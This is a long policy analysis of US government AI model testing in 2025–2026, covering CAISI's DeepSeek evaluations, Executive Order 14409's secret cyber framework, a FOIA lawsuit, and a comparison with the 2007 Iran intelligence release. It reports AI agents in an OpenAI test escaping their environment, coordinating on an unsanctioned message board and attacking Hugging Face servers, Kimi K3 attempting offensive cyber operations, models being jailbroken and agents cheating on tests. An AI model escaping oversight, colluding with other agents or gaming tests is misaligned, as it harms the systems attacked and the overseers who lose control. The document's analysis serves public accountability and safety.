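The jailbreaking result is the clearest because it gives both rates and the difference is very large. The result on party narratives is less dramatic than it sounds. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed misleading party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An American company using the model in English would rarely see the problem, but a Chinese-language news service should worry about it.

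How serious these weaknesses are depends on how a company uses the model. Hijacking matters a great deal if an agent can read a company's email and run programs, and very little if the model only summarises public documents. A company can also add its own safeguards.

### The Commerce Secretary's message

In its announcement, NIST quoted Lutnick before describing the tests. He said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

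The tests support part of the Secretary's statement. DeepSeek's models did trail the best American ones, and they were much easier to misuse. But CAISI had tested only three models from one company, so its results can't be generalized to foreign AI. NIST was also more careful than the Secretary, writing that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI described its findings as preliminary in the technical report, acknowledged limits in its methods and did not claim that any model was superior overall.

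Politicians quickly used the report. Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, hoped it would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Axios also quotes Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, who defended the findings and said they confirmed long-standing warnings that Chinese models were easier to subvert and were spreading fast. In June 2026 the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office defended the centre's published work on DeepSeek as helpful to researchers, developers and businesses that want to avoid unsafe models. This is a good argument for publishing, because a business choosing a model can't act on a jailbreaking rate that is classified.

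Hartford made the sharpest criticism in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, where he called the report advocacy research. He objected that CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders can't reproduce, tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models, which anyone can download and run. He suspected that open models in general have fewer safeguards than models that companies run on their own servers.

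He was wrong that there was no such comparison, because gpt-oss is an open model. But NIST's announcement doesn't give gpt-oss's security scores separately, so readers can't tell from it whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek. He was right about bias. Checking for foreign influence was part of CAISI's remit, but testing only for Chinese narratives can't show which country's models are more politically neutral. His complaint about private benchmarks is weaker, because there are good reasons to hide test questions.

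The technical report and the political message were therefore separate documents, but the department presented them together. I found no sign in NIST's account that Lutnick's office altered the measurements.

The message overstated the findings by dropping the word "may" and treating one company's models as representative of all foreign AI. British ministers made a similar but far more damaging mistake in their 2002 dossier on Iraq. The choice of subject was also political, because the Action Plan had specifically asked for evaluations of Chinese models.

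### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's next DeepSeek report is some evidence that its testers could publish results that didn't suit the Secretary's message. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) came out on 1 May 2026 without a statement from Lutnick. It found that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models but cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

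To compare models across different benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

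DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 only about two months behind. V4 scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, but only 44% to 78% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks that favored its model, or V4's training data may have included material resembling the public questions. The public tests may also have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

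CAISI took several steps that make its version more believable. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also disclosed that it had estimated V4's cyber score from a sample of the tasks. But the report covers only capability and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the security problems of 2025.

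### The end of the memorandum

The division between open and classified testing was already becoming less clear. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the companies had renegotiated earlier agreements to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's directions. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the testing would take place in classified environments, although Biden had assigned the unclassified work to the centre's predecessor.

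The arrangement made it easier for CAISI to use classified material, and the announcement didn't require it to publish its findings, though testing in a secure room doesn't automatically make the results classified. CAISI had also just changed directors. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says the previous director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days.

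On 5 June 2026 Trump formally replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum's main aim is to get AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and most of its provisions on testing concern whether the systems they use are reliable and secure. The director of national intelligence and the NSA must propose standard testing methods, which the government will publish only "where appropriate".

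The public text contains no replacement for section 3.3. It doesn't require any agency to test commercial models for dangerous capabilities before release, share results within 30 days or report on them to the president each year. The Commerce Secretary isn't among the officials it addresses. Trump ordered a new classified annex within 90 days, which may include some of these duties, but the public can't check.

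CAISI could keep testing under the Action Plan and its own agreements with companies, neither of which depended on the memorandum. But cyber testing got a separate new classified process that same month under Executive Order 14409.

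## What happened when the United States moved AI testing further into secrecy in 2026?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before he replaced Biden's memorandum. The order set up a classified process under the NSA for judging how good new AI models are at cyber attacks. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. By August the White House had finished its rules for examining new models before release. It declined to publish them, although an official said they weren't classified.

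### Executive Order 14409

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency) until 1 August to do two things. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

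Their first job was to build a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision, but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The wording is slightly unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models are above it. This may not matter much in practice, since nobody outside the classified process can apply the threshold.

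The second job was to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", which receive the model before other customers do.

The early access is sensible because a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Defenders who get it first can repair some of the flaws before attackers find them. The order mentions critical infrastructure in particular.

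In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. Trump set no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for testing. CyberScoop reports that on 21 May Trump postponed that version hours before the White House was due to announce its signing.

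Section 3 also says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Formally, a developer can ignore the process and can release a model even if it is covered. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court and no appeal procedure for a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model. Since officials decide how much of an assessment to share, a company might learn that its model is covered without learning which tests led to that decision.

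### What the order leaves out

The benchmarking covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. The 2024 memorandum assigned biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomy risks to one channel or another. CAISI is still responsible for biological and chemical testing, but its remit no longer mentions autonomy, and neither does the order.

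Events in July showed why this omission matters. In the *Complaint* (2026) that opened its lawsuit, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, says that AI models in an internal OpenAI test escaped their testing environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. The two groups found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 of them had taken part in the attack. A cyber benchmark can measure whether a model is able to carry out such an attack without measuring whether it would start one unasked.

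The order also doesn't require anyone to report the test results to Congress or the public. Like the 2024 memorandum, it calls for capability evaluations but not for a risk assessment based on them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out further gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. The briefing also notes that early access could help agencies find weaknesses and routes to misuse sooner.

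The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the government has enough people for the work. The Trump administration had cut the staff of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA has far more expertise, but the process would produce no public results, so outsiders would have trouble judging the quality of the testing.

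### The pause at CAISI

The main account of what officials restricted at CAISI is a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, based on unnamed sources and summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. According to the report, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while agencies put the new executive order into effect. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies.

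The reported reason was concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber attacks or biological weapons. There was also a dispute over responsibilities, because some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In its statement to the Journal, the White House didn't address the pause and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

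A short pause is easy to defend, because it makes sense not to publish cyber results the week before agencies decide which kinds to classify. But that can't explain the concern about biological weapons, because the new classified process doesn't cover biology. It also can't explain a long pause, since officials finished the framework by 1 August and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, still described the centre on 8 November as having stopped publishing its research.

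At least two assessments appeared after the pause began. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quotes the evaluation in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Khanna (2026), the two bodies found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June.

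It is therefore hard to say exactly what the pause stopped. CAISI's three earlier public evaluations also covered Chinese models, so that work seems to have continued. Khanna complains that CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship, which the AI Action Plan specifically called for. But CAISI's May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro already covered only capability and cost, so the June instruction can't fully explain the change.

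The public is most likely to lose findings about American models, on which CAISI had already published little. An American company can read a government warning about Kimi K3's cyber behaviour but has no comparable recent report on Claude or GPT. The Kimi K3 evaluation is also a counterexample to the argument for the pause. Two governments told the public that a powerful model would attempt cyber attacks, and the finding, as Khanna quotes it, doesn't explain how to carry one out.

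CAISI's public record also shrank. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reports that the Commerce Department removed its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation.

Some of NIST's work stayed public. On 27 July it introduced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the platform as using exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. CAISI's page still has a research blog, which includes a post on how AI agents cheat in tests.

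### CAISI and the White House

CAISI also became less independent during the year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross already had a role at CAISI when he helped to order the pause.

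By November the centre, now officially called CAISSI, had no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, since its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

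Both views could be right. Officials close to the president are more likely to have their warnings read, but they may find it harder to publish something that embarrasses him. That difficulty would matter less if the centre had a duty to publish, but the 2024 memorandum did not give it one.

### Trusted partners before the framework

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave the company 90 minutes to comply with the directive. The government cited national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that the company said it would disable both models for all customers. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had used this export-control power to restrict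 access to an AI model before.

The government first restored access to Mythos 5 only for organisations it had designated as trusted partners. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its new models to partners that officials had vetted. The government did not publish the partners' names or the criteria for choosing them.

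In June, officials were already deciding who could use the most capable models, while the framework for those decisions was still being written. The episode also weakened the claim that the process was voluntary, because a developer that has just watched a competitor lose worldwide access to its product in an afternoon will probably think carefully before declining an invitation from the same government.

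### The unpublished framework

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official wouldn't say what was in it. Asked about this, the official said that some things may be unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to the complaint. The next day the White House went through the framework with a select group of companies.

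What the public knows about its contents comes mostly from people briefed on White House meetings, who spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which set out the nonprofit's legal arguments, collects these reports:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk. The framework apparently doesn't define either of those conditions clearly.
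- The framework excludes open models.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every access, and the company restricts its own employees' use of it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.

If the first report is right, the framework may be broader than the order, because "national security" could include biological weapons as well as cyber attacks, but outsiders can't check this.

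Excluding open models makes some practical sense, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But it also means the framework doesn't cover Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. The government's public channel now reports mostly on open Chinese models, while its secret one examines closed American models. Neither gives the public a comparison of the two groups' cyber risks, which would help a hospital or bank judge which models its attackers are likely to use.

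### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the programme.

Protect Democracy asked for the same things about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House announced on 14 July to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The group didn't ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the agencies to explain any refusal in an index and to say how much of each document they could release.

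The requester asked for a fast answer because new models were going through the review every few weeks. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office wanted the request delivered another way. The other two agencies didn't respond within the ten-day limit to the request for faster handling.

Protect Democracy sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. Its proposed order would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and, by 30 September, to produce the records and an index of anything withheld.

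In mid-September the science office released the first records, 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the fact that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms that AI companies had received for GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

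On 30 October the cyber director's office answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had struck an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives a detailed account of the letter and its index:

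| Withheld records | Pages | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter telling AI companies which trusted partners they could give early access, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The dates in the last row confirm that officials were clearing trusted partners at least five weeks before they finished the framework. The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

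### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects classified information only if it meets the criteria of Executive Order 13526 and officials have classified it properly, according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington. The October letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified.

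There are some innocent explanations. The official may have been wrong, or somebody may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a document even after someone has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official involved. The government also shared the framework and the partner lists with companies. If these were classified at the time, the recipients should have had clearances.

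Exemption 3 covers information that another law requires the government to keep secret. Here the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That law applies more naturally to material that companies sent in than to a policy that officials wrote, and even a list of customers isn't obviously information about a threat.

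Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that AI companies submitted in confidence. This is probably its strongest argument for withholding the names, because a company's list of its best customers is valuable to competitors. The argument doesn't cover the criteria officials used to approve or reject a name.

Exemption 5 protects some internal government communications. The letter cites three kinds: communications with the president, advice given before a decision, and confidential legal advice. The May draft, which includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, is the kind of document this exemption is meant to protect. The finished framework is harder to withhold as advice given before a decision because it is the decision itself, but the protection for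 presidential communications may still cover it.

The draft order is also the only record the government cited on its legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If no other record exists, the public explanation of the programme's legal basis is the opening line of the signed order, which refers generally to the Constitution and the laws of the United States.

A judge can read the withheld pages in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. On 6 November, Bot Mutiny reported that it had found no such ruling in the documents it reviewed.

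### Is the secrecy justified?

The security argument is strongest for keeping the partner lists secret. A trusted partner holds an unreleased model that a foreign intelligence service would want, and a published list would show that service where to look. The Next Web reports that several federal officials had questioned early government access to models because it could attract foreign spies. The same concern applies to the details of the secure environment where the government examines a model, but much less to the ordinary parts of the framework, such as who can apply to be a partner and how long a review lasts.

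Supporters of a light approach also value speed. Trump's order criticises "overly burdensome regulation", and the final version cut the review from 90 days to 30. Officials can revise a private framework as models improve, without the delays of formal rule-making. But publishing a finished seven-page document wouldn't have slowed any of this down.

The framework's voluntary status doesn't justify keeping it secret. The argument for secrecy is that the government has imposed no rule, so there is no rule to publish. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A more cautious legal commentary on Mondaq warns that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. Officials would lose little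 by publishing a framework that is only an offer, and the public has more reason to see one that companies can't really refuse.

Protect Democracy argues more broadly against secrecy. Companies outside the framework can't know why officials excluded them or what they are missing, and courts can't review a decision they can't identify. Independent researchers can't tell whether the government tests for the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. California lawmakers were considering their own AI standards without knowing what the federal ones were.

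The group also worries about favouritism. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has a record of using its regulatory powers to reward some companies and punish others. Earlier in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Early access to a frontier model could be worth a great deal to a bank or software company, and officials help decide who gets it.

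There is no public evidence that officials have chosen partners unfairly. The October letter is somewhat reassuring, because if the names came from the AI companies' customer lists, officials had less freedom to add their friends, though they could still have removed names they disliked. The obvious place to check is the 46 pages of letters and emails, which an independent reviewer with a clearance could read without making the names public.

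Semafor reports that in September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. They argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a lack of accountability would reduce public trust in the government, and that open discussion would help the United States keep its lead over China. They asked for the parameters of the review, which a government can publish while keeping its test questions secret.

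### The response in Congress

Members of both parties objected, though not to the same things. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios to criticise the pause at CAISI. He supported the NSA's role in classified cyber testing and took the threat of foreign theft seriously, but he still wanted officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

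Democrats were more critical of the administration as a whole. In early August Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called its approach "unfocused" and "ad hoc" and asked for clear rules, according to Fortune (2026). Senate Democrats claimed that the uncertainty was driving American companies towards cheaper Chinese models. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the departures of CAISI's directors, the removal of the testing agreements from its website and the block on its reports.

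Letters like these can embarrass officials but can't force them to reply. Congress could go further by requiring testing by law. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that covers transparency and security testing.

Congress also has some leverage over GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, which shields companies from liability when they share threat information. A senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, which keeps coming up for renewal. It was due to expire on 30 September, and on 8 August the Senate voted to extend it to 11 December. Legislators could ask to see the clearinghouse's terms before they agree to a longer extension.

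## What did releasing the key judgments on Iran in 2007 achieve, and at what cost?

In 2026 the White House refused to publish a framework that one of its own officials had called unclassified. By contrast, on 3 December 2007 President George W. Bush's administration published the key judgments of a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, six days after the heads of the intelligence agencies had decided against it. The release corrected a mistake that US officials had repeated in public for more than two years, but many readers wrongly concluded from it that Iran had stopped everything that could lead to a bomb.

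### How the key judgments came out

In May 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Officials kept repeating this in public. In February 2007 Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told a Senate panel that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress feared that Bush was preparing for war, and Congress passed a law requiring a new estimate, as Best notes.

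The fullest account of what followed is *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study for the CIA by Gregory Treverton of RAND. A draft from June 2007 reached almost the same conclusions as in 2005. New intelligence then arrived, and the analysts reexamined all the evidence, old and new, and added an annex on other possible explanations for what they had found. One worry was that Iran had planted the information. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, said in an interview (Fingar and Bruno, *Fingar*) that three teams had checked for deception and found none.

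The decision about publication changed within six weeks:

- On 24 October McConnell told the agencies not to declassify key judgments, and not to draft them with publication in mind. He feared that analysts would otherwise write less boldly, according to Aftergood (2007), in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates*.
- On 27 November the agency heads approved the estimate. They began the meeting by deciding not to release any of it.
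- On 28 November Bush learned the result. McConnell recalled in Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009) that the president told him it didn't match his public statements. McConnell replied that it didn't match his own either.
- Over the weekend of 1 and 2 December Bush decided to release the key judgments.
- On Monday 3 December McConnell's office published them.

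The full estimate had 140 pages and nearly 1,500 source notes. The public got about three pages of judgments, along with a general explanation of how the agencies write estimates and what they mean by terms such as "high confidence".

McConnell's deputy, Kerr (2007), gave the official reason for the release in *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence*. The agencies had made many public statements based on the 2005 assessment and wanted the public record to be accurate. Bush wrote in his memoir that he expected such a stunning finding to leak at once, and wanted to "shape the news stories with the facts". Congress had also asked for an unclassified summary, as the Federation of American Scientists noted the day after the release.

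Kerr wrote as if the agencies had decided to release the key judgments themselves. Fingar later complained that the White House had ordered the release but "declined to take responsibility" for it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009). That refusal left critics free to accuse the agencies of publishing the finding to sabotage the president's policy.

### The footnote

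The key judgments opened with the finding, which the agencies held "with high confidence", that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003. The rest of the sentence gave a second judgment, with moderate-to-high confidence, that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

A country that wants a nuclear missile needs bomb-grade material, a working warhead and the missile itself. The material is the hardest to get. Iran was openly enriching uranium, a process that makes fuel for power stations but can also make material for a bomb, and the UN Security Council had ordered it to stop. A footnote to the first clause of the key judgments limited "nuclear weapons program" to warhead work and secret work on uranium, which excluded the open enrichment. Under that definition, Iran had halted its "program" while continuing the activity that worried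 other governments most.

| Activity | What the agencies judged in 2007 | Place in the key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Warhead design | Halted in 2003 (high confidence) and not restarted by mid-2007 (moderate confidence) | Opening clause and the points below it |
| Secret uranium work | Probably halted in 2003 and not restarted by mid-2007 | Sixth judgment |
| Declared enrichment | Continuing, and probably able to produce enough material for a bomb at some point in 2010–2015 (moderate confidence) | Third and fourth judgments |
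| Ballistic missiles | Not stated | Left out, though the full estimate covered them |

The agencies had hardly changed their view of how soon Iran could have enough material for a bomb. They were also less certain about the halt than the opening of the key judgments suggested. The Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had stopped its entire weapons programme, and no agency claimed to know whether Iran intended at that time to build a weapon.

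Some of this was lost within hours. Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker* proposed a better headline for the document, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. But it dropped the word "weapons" when it quoted the opening sentence, so Iran appeared to have halted its whole nuclear programme. Further down, it quoted the forecast about enriched uranium but not the footnote.

The agency heads had put the halt in Iran's nuclear weapons program first because it was the biggest change from the 2005 estimate, and under new standards analysts were supposed to draw attention to changed judgments. That order suited specialists, who already knew that Iran was still enriching uranium. Treverton points out that the key judgments don't explain that the supply of bomb material determines how fast Iran could get a weapon. Without that fact, an ordinary reader couldn't tell how much the first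 sentence mattered.

McConnell himself later got the definition of "program" wrong. In January 2009 he told reporters that Iran had halted the design of a warhead and that this was all the agencies had reported. But the footnote defining the term also covered secret enrichment, which the agencies thought Iran had probably halted too. If the head of US intelligence could misremember the definition, newspaper readers were unlikely to get it right.

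The foreign policy scholar Philip Gordon was harsher, arguing in *The Iranian Nuclear Program after the National Intelligence Estimate* (2008) that the definition was misleading and made it more likely that Iran could develop a weapons capability without international opposition. Fingar answered such criticism by saying that the full estimate dealt at length with enrichment and missiles, and that "you can't fit the whole book on the book jacket". That is a fair defence of the analysts but not of the release, because the public saw only the key judgments.

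### Hadley's dilemma

Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, later called the affair "a Greek tragedy". The 2005 judgment was public and the new estimate was going to Congress, so if the administration stayed silent, members would compare the two and accuse it of hiding evidence that weakened its case against Iran. Hadley also couldn't rewrite the text for ordinary readers, because Congress would compare the public version with the classified one and accuse him of manipulation. McConnell, who said he felt "trapped" for the same reason, made only trivial changes.

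Much of this caution came from Iraq. In October 2002 the government published a white paper on Iraq's weapons that left out the dissents in the classified estimate. The agencies then adopted a formal rule, which Fingar describes in The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013). A public version must accurately reflect the classified one, including any dissents, and officials may remove sensitive information but may not replace it. The rule protected the public from rewritten findings, but it also meant that officials released a text written for specialists almost word for word.

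The analysts could probably have solved the problem by putting a separate, clearly labelled page before the key judgments to explain what a bomb requires and which part Iran had stopped. This would have left the agreed text unchanged, and the government was already publishing several explanatory pages with it.

Hadley tried to do the same thing aloud at a briefing that afternoon. *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Stephen Hadley* (Hadley, 2007) records him explaining the three requirements, calling bomb-grade uranium "the long pole in the tent" and going through the footnote. The reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years, and why Bush had talked about World War III in October. Their questions were reasonable, but they also had good reason to discount an explanation from the man whose policy was in trouble. A page signed by the analysts might have worked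 better, though they would have had only a weekend to write it.

### War and sanctions

Bush wrote in his memoir that the estimate "tied my hands on the military side" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Warmonger*, 2010). Outside experts Goodman and Bowen concluded in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (2008) that the release had removed any grounds for military action against Iran's nuclear programme for the foreseeable future.

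Bush would have known about the finding even if it had stayed secret, but publication made it harder for him to act as though he didn't. Whether that was a benefit or a cost depends on one's view of a war with Iran, which Bush might not have started anyway. Fingar says that preventing a war was never the analysts' aim, and he suspects that critics misjudged what senior officials wanted.

Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, made the best case for the release in Government Executive's *Keeping Secrets*. He thought it inconceivable that the government should withhold the agencies' view of Iran's programme while presidential advisers were hinting at an imminent attack. The government had also used the 2005 judgment to win its allies' support for sanctions, so it was only fair to tell them that the judgment had changed. Fingar, who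 disliked seeing his work published, found that argument hard to dispute.

The diplomatic harm is easier to trace. On Saturday 1 December, Nicholas Burns, the State Department official in charge of the talks, met his counterparts from Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany in Paris. He knew about the new estimate but had to keep it secret. The six governments agreed on the outline of a new UN sanctions resolution, and the other five learned of the estimate two days later. The Washington Post's *U.N. Imposes New Sanctions on Iran* (2008) reports that Burns quickly reached the Europeans by phone, but Russia and China took two days to call back.

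The Security Council adopted new sanctions on Iran on 3 March 2008. Fourteen countries voted in favour and Indonesia abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008). But the resolution was much weaker than the Bush administration had wanted. Most of the trade and financial measures were voluntary. Negotiators had dropped action against Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the resolution called for extra "vigilance" over two large Iranian banks instead of sanctioning them.

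The vote went ahead, so Bruce Riedel, a former CIA official, overstated the effect when he said that the estimate had "put a stake through the heart of diplomacy on Iran". Current and former US officials told The Washington Post that the estimate had done more than anything else to weaken the resolution, but some of them had an interest in blaming it. Arms Control Today reported that China and Russia had already resisted wider sanctions for months. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2008) found that France and Britain still wanted to go ahead because the agencies had confirmed that Iran once had a secret weapons programme. It found that China and Russia now saw less urgency. The release probably gave reluctant governments a better argument for what they already preferred.

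Releasing the judgments so quickly also caused some of the damage. If Bush had waited a week, Burns could have briefed the other five governments privately and explained why enrichment still mattered. But waiting even a week seemed risky because the judgments might leak.

### Named analysts and exposed sources

Critics attacked the officials involved. A Wall Street Journal editorial, quoted by the partisan blog Power Line, cited an intelligence source who called Fingar, Vann Van Diepen and Kenneth Brill "hyper-partisan anti-Bush officials". Van Diepen had led the work on the estimate, and Brill was a former ambassador to the UN's nuclear inspectors. A commentary from FPRI, a Philadelphia think tank, named the same three men and accused intelligence analysts of a "relentless guerrilla campaign" against the president. It also blamed the agencies for a leak, although Bush had ordered the release.

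The commentary made some reasonable points. Its author noticed the footnote and objected that the agencies had published a dramatic reversal without showing the evidence. But outsiders who hadn't read the estimate couldn't tell whether its authors had slanted it. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, was able to judge, and he told Treverton that he had kept Fingar and Van Diepen in his office for several afternoons, demanding that they prove their case, and that they did. Kerr (2007) issued a second statement on 8 December to defend the analysts' work. Fingar thinks the attacks had no effect on policy, though they probably discouraged other analysts from putting their names to unwelcome findings.

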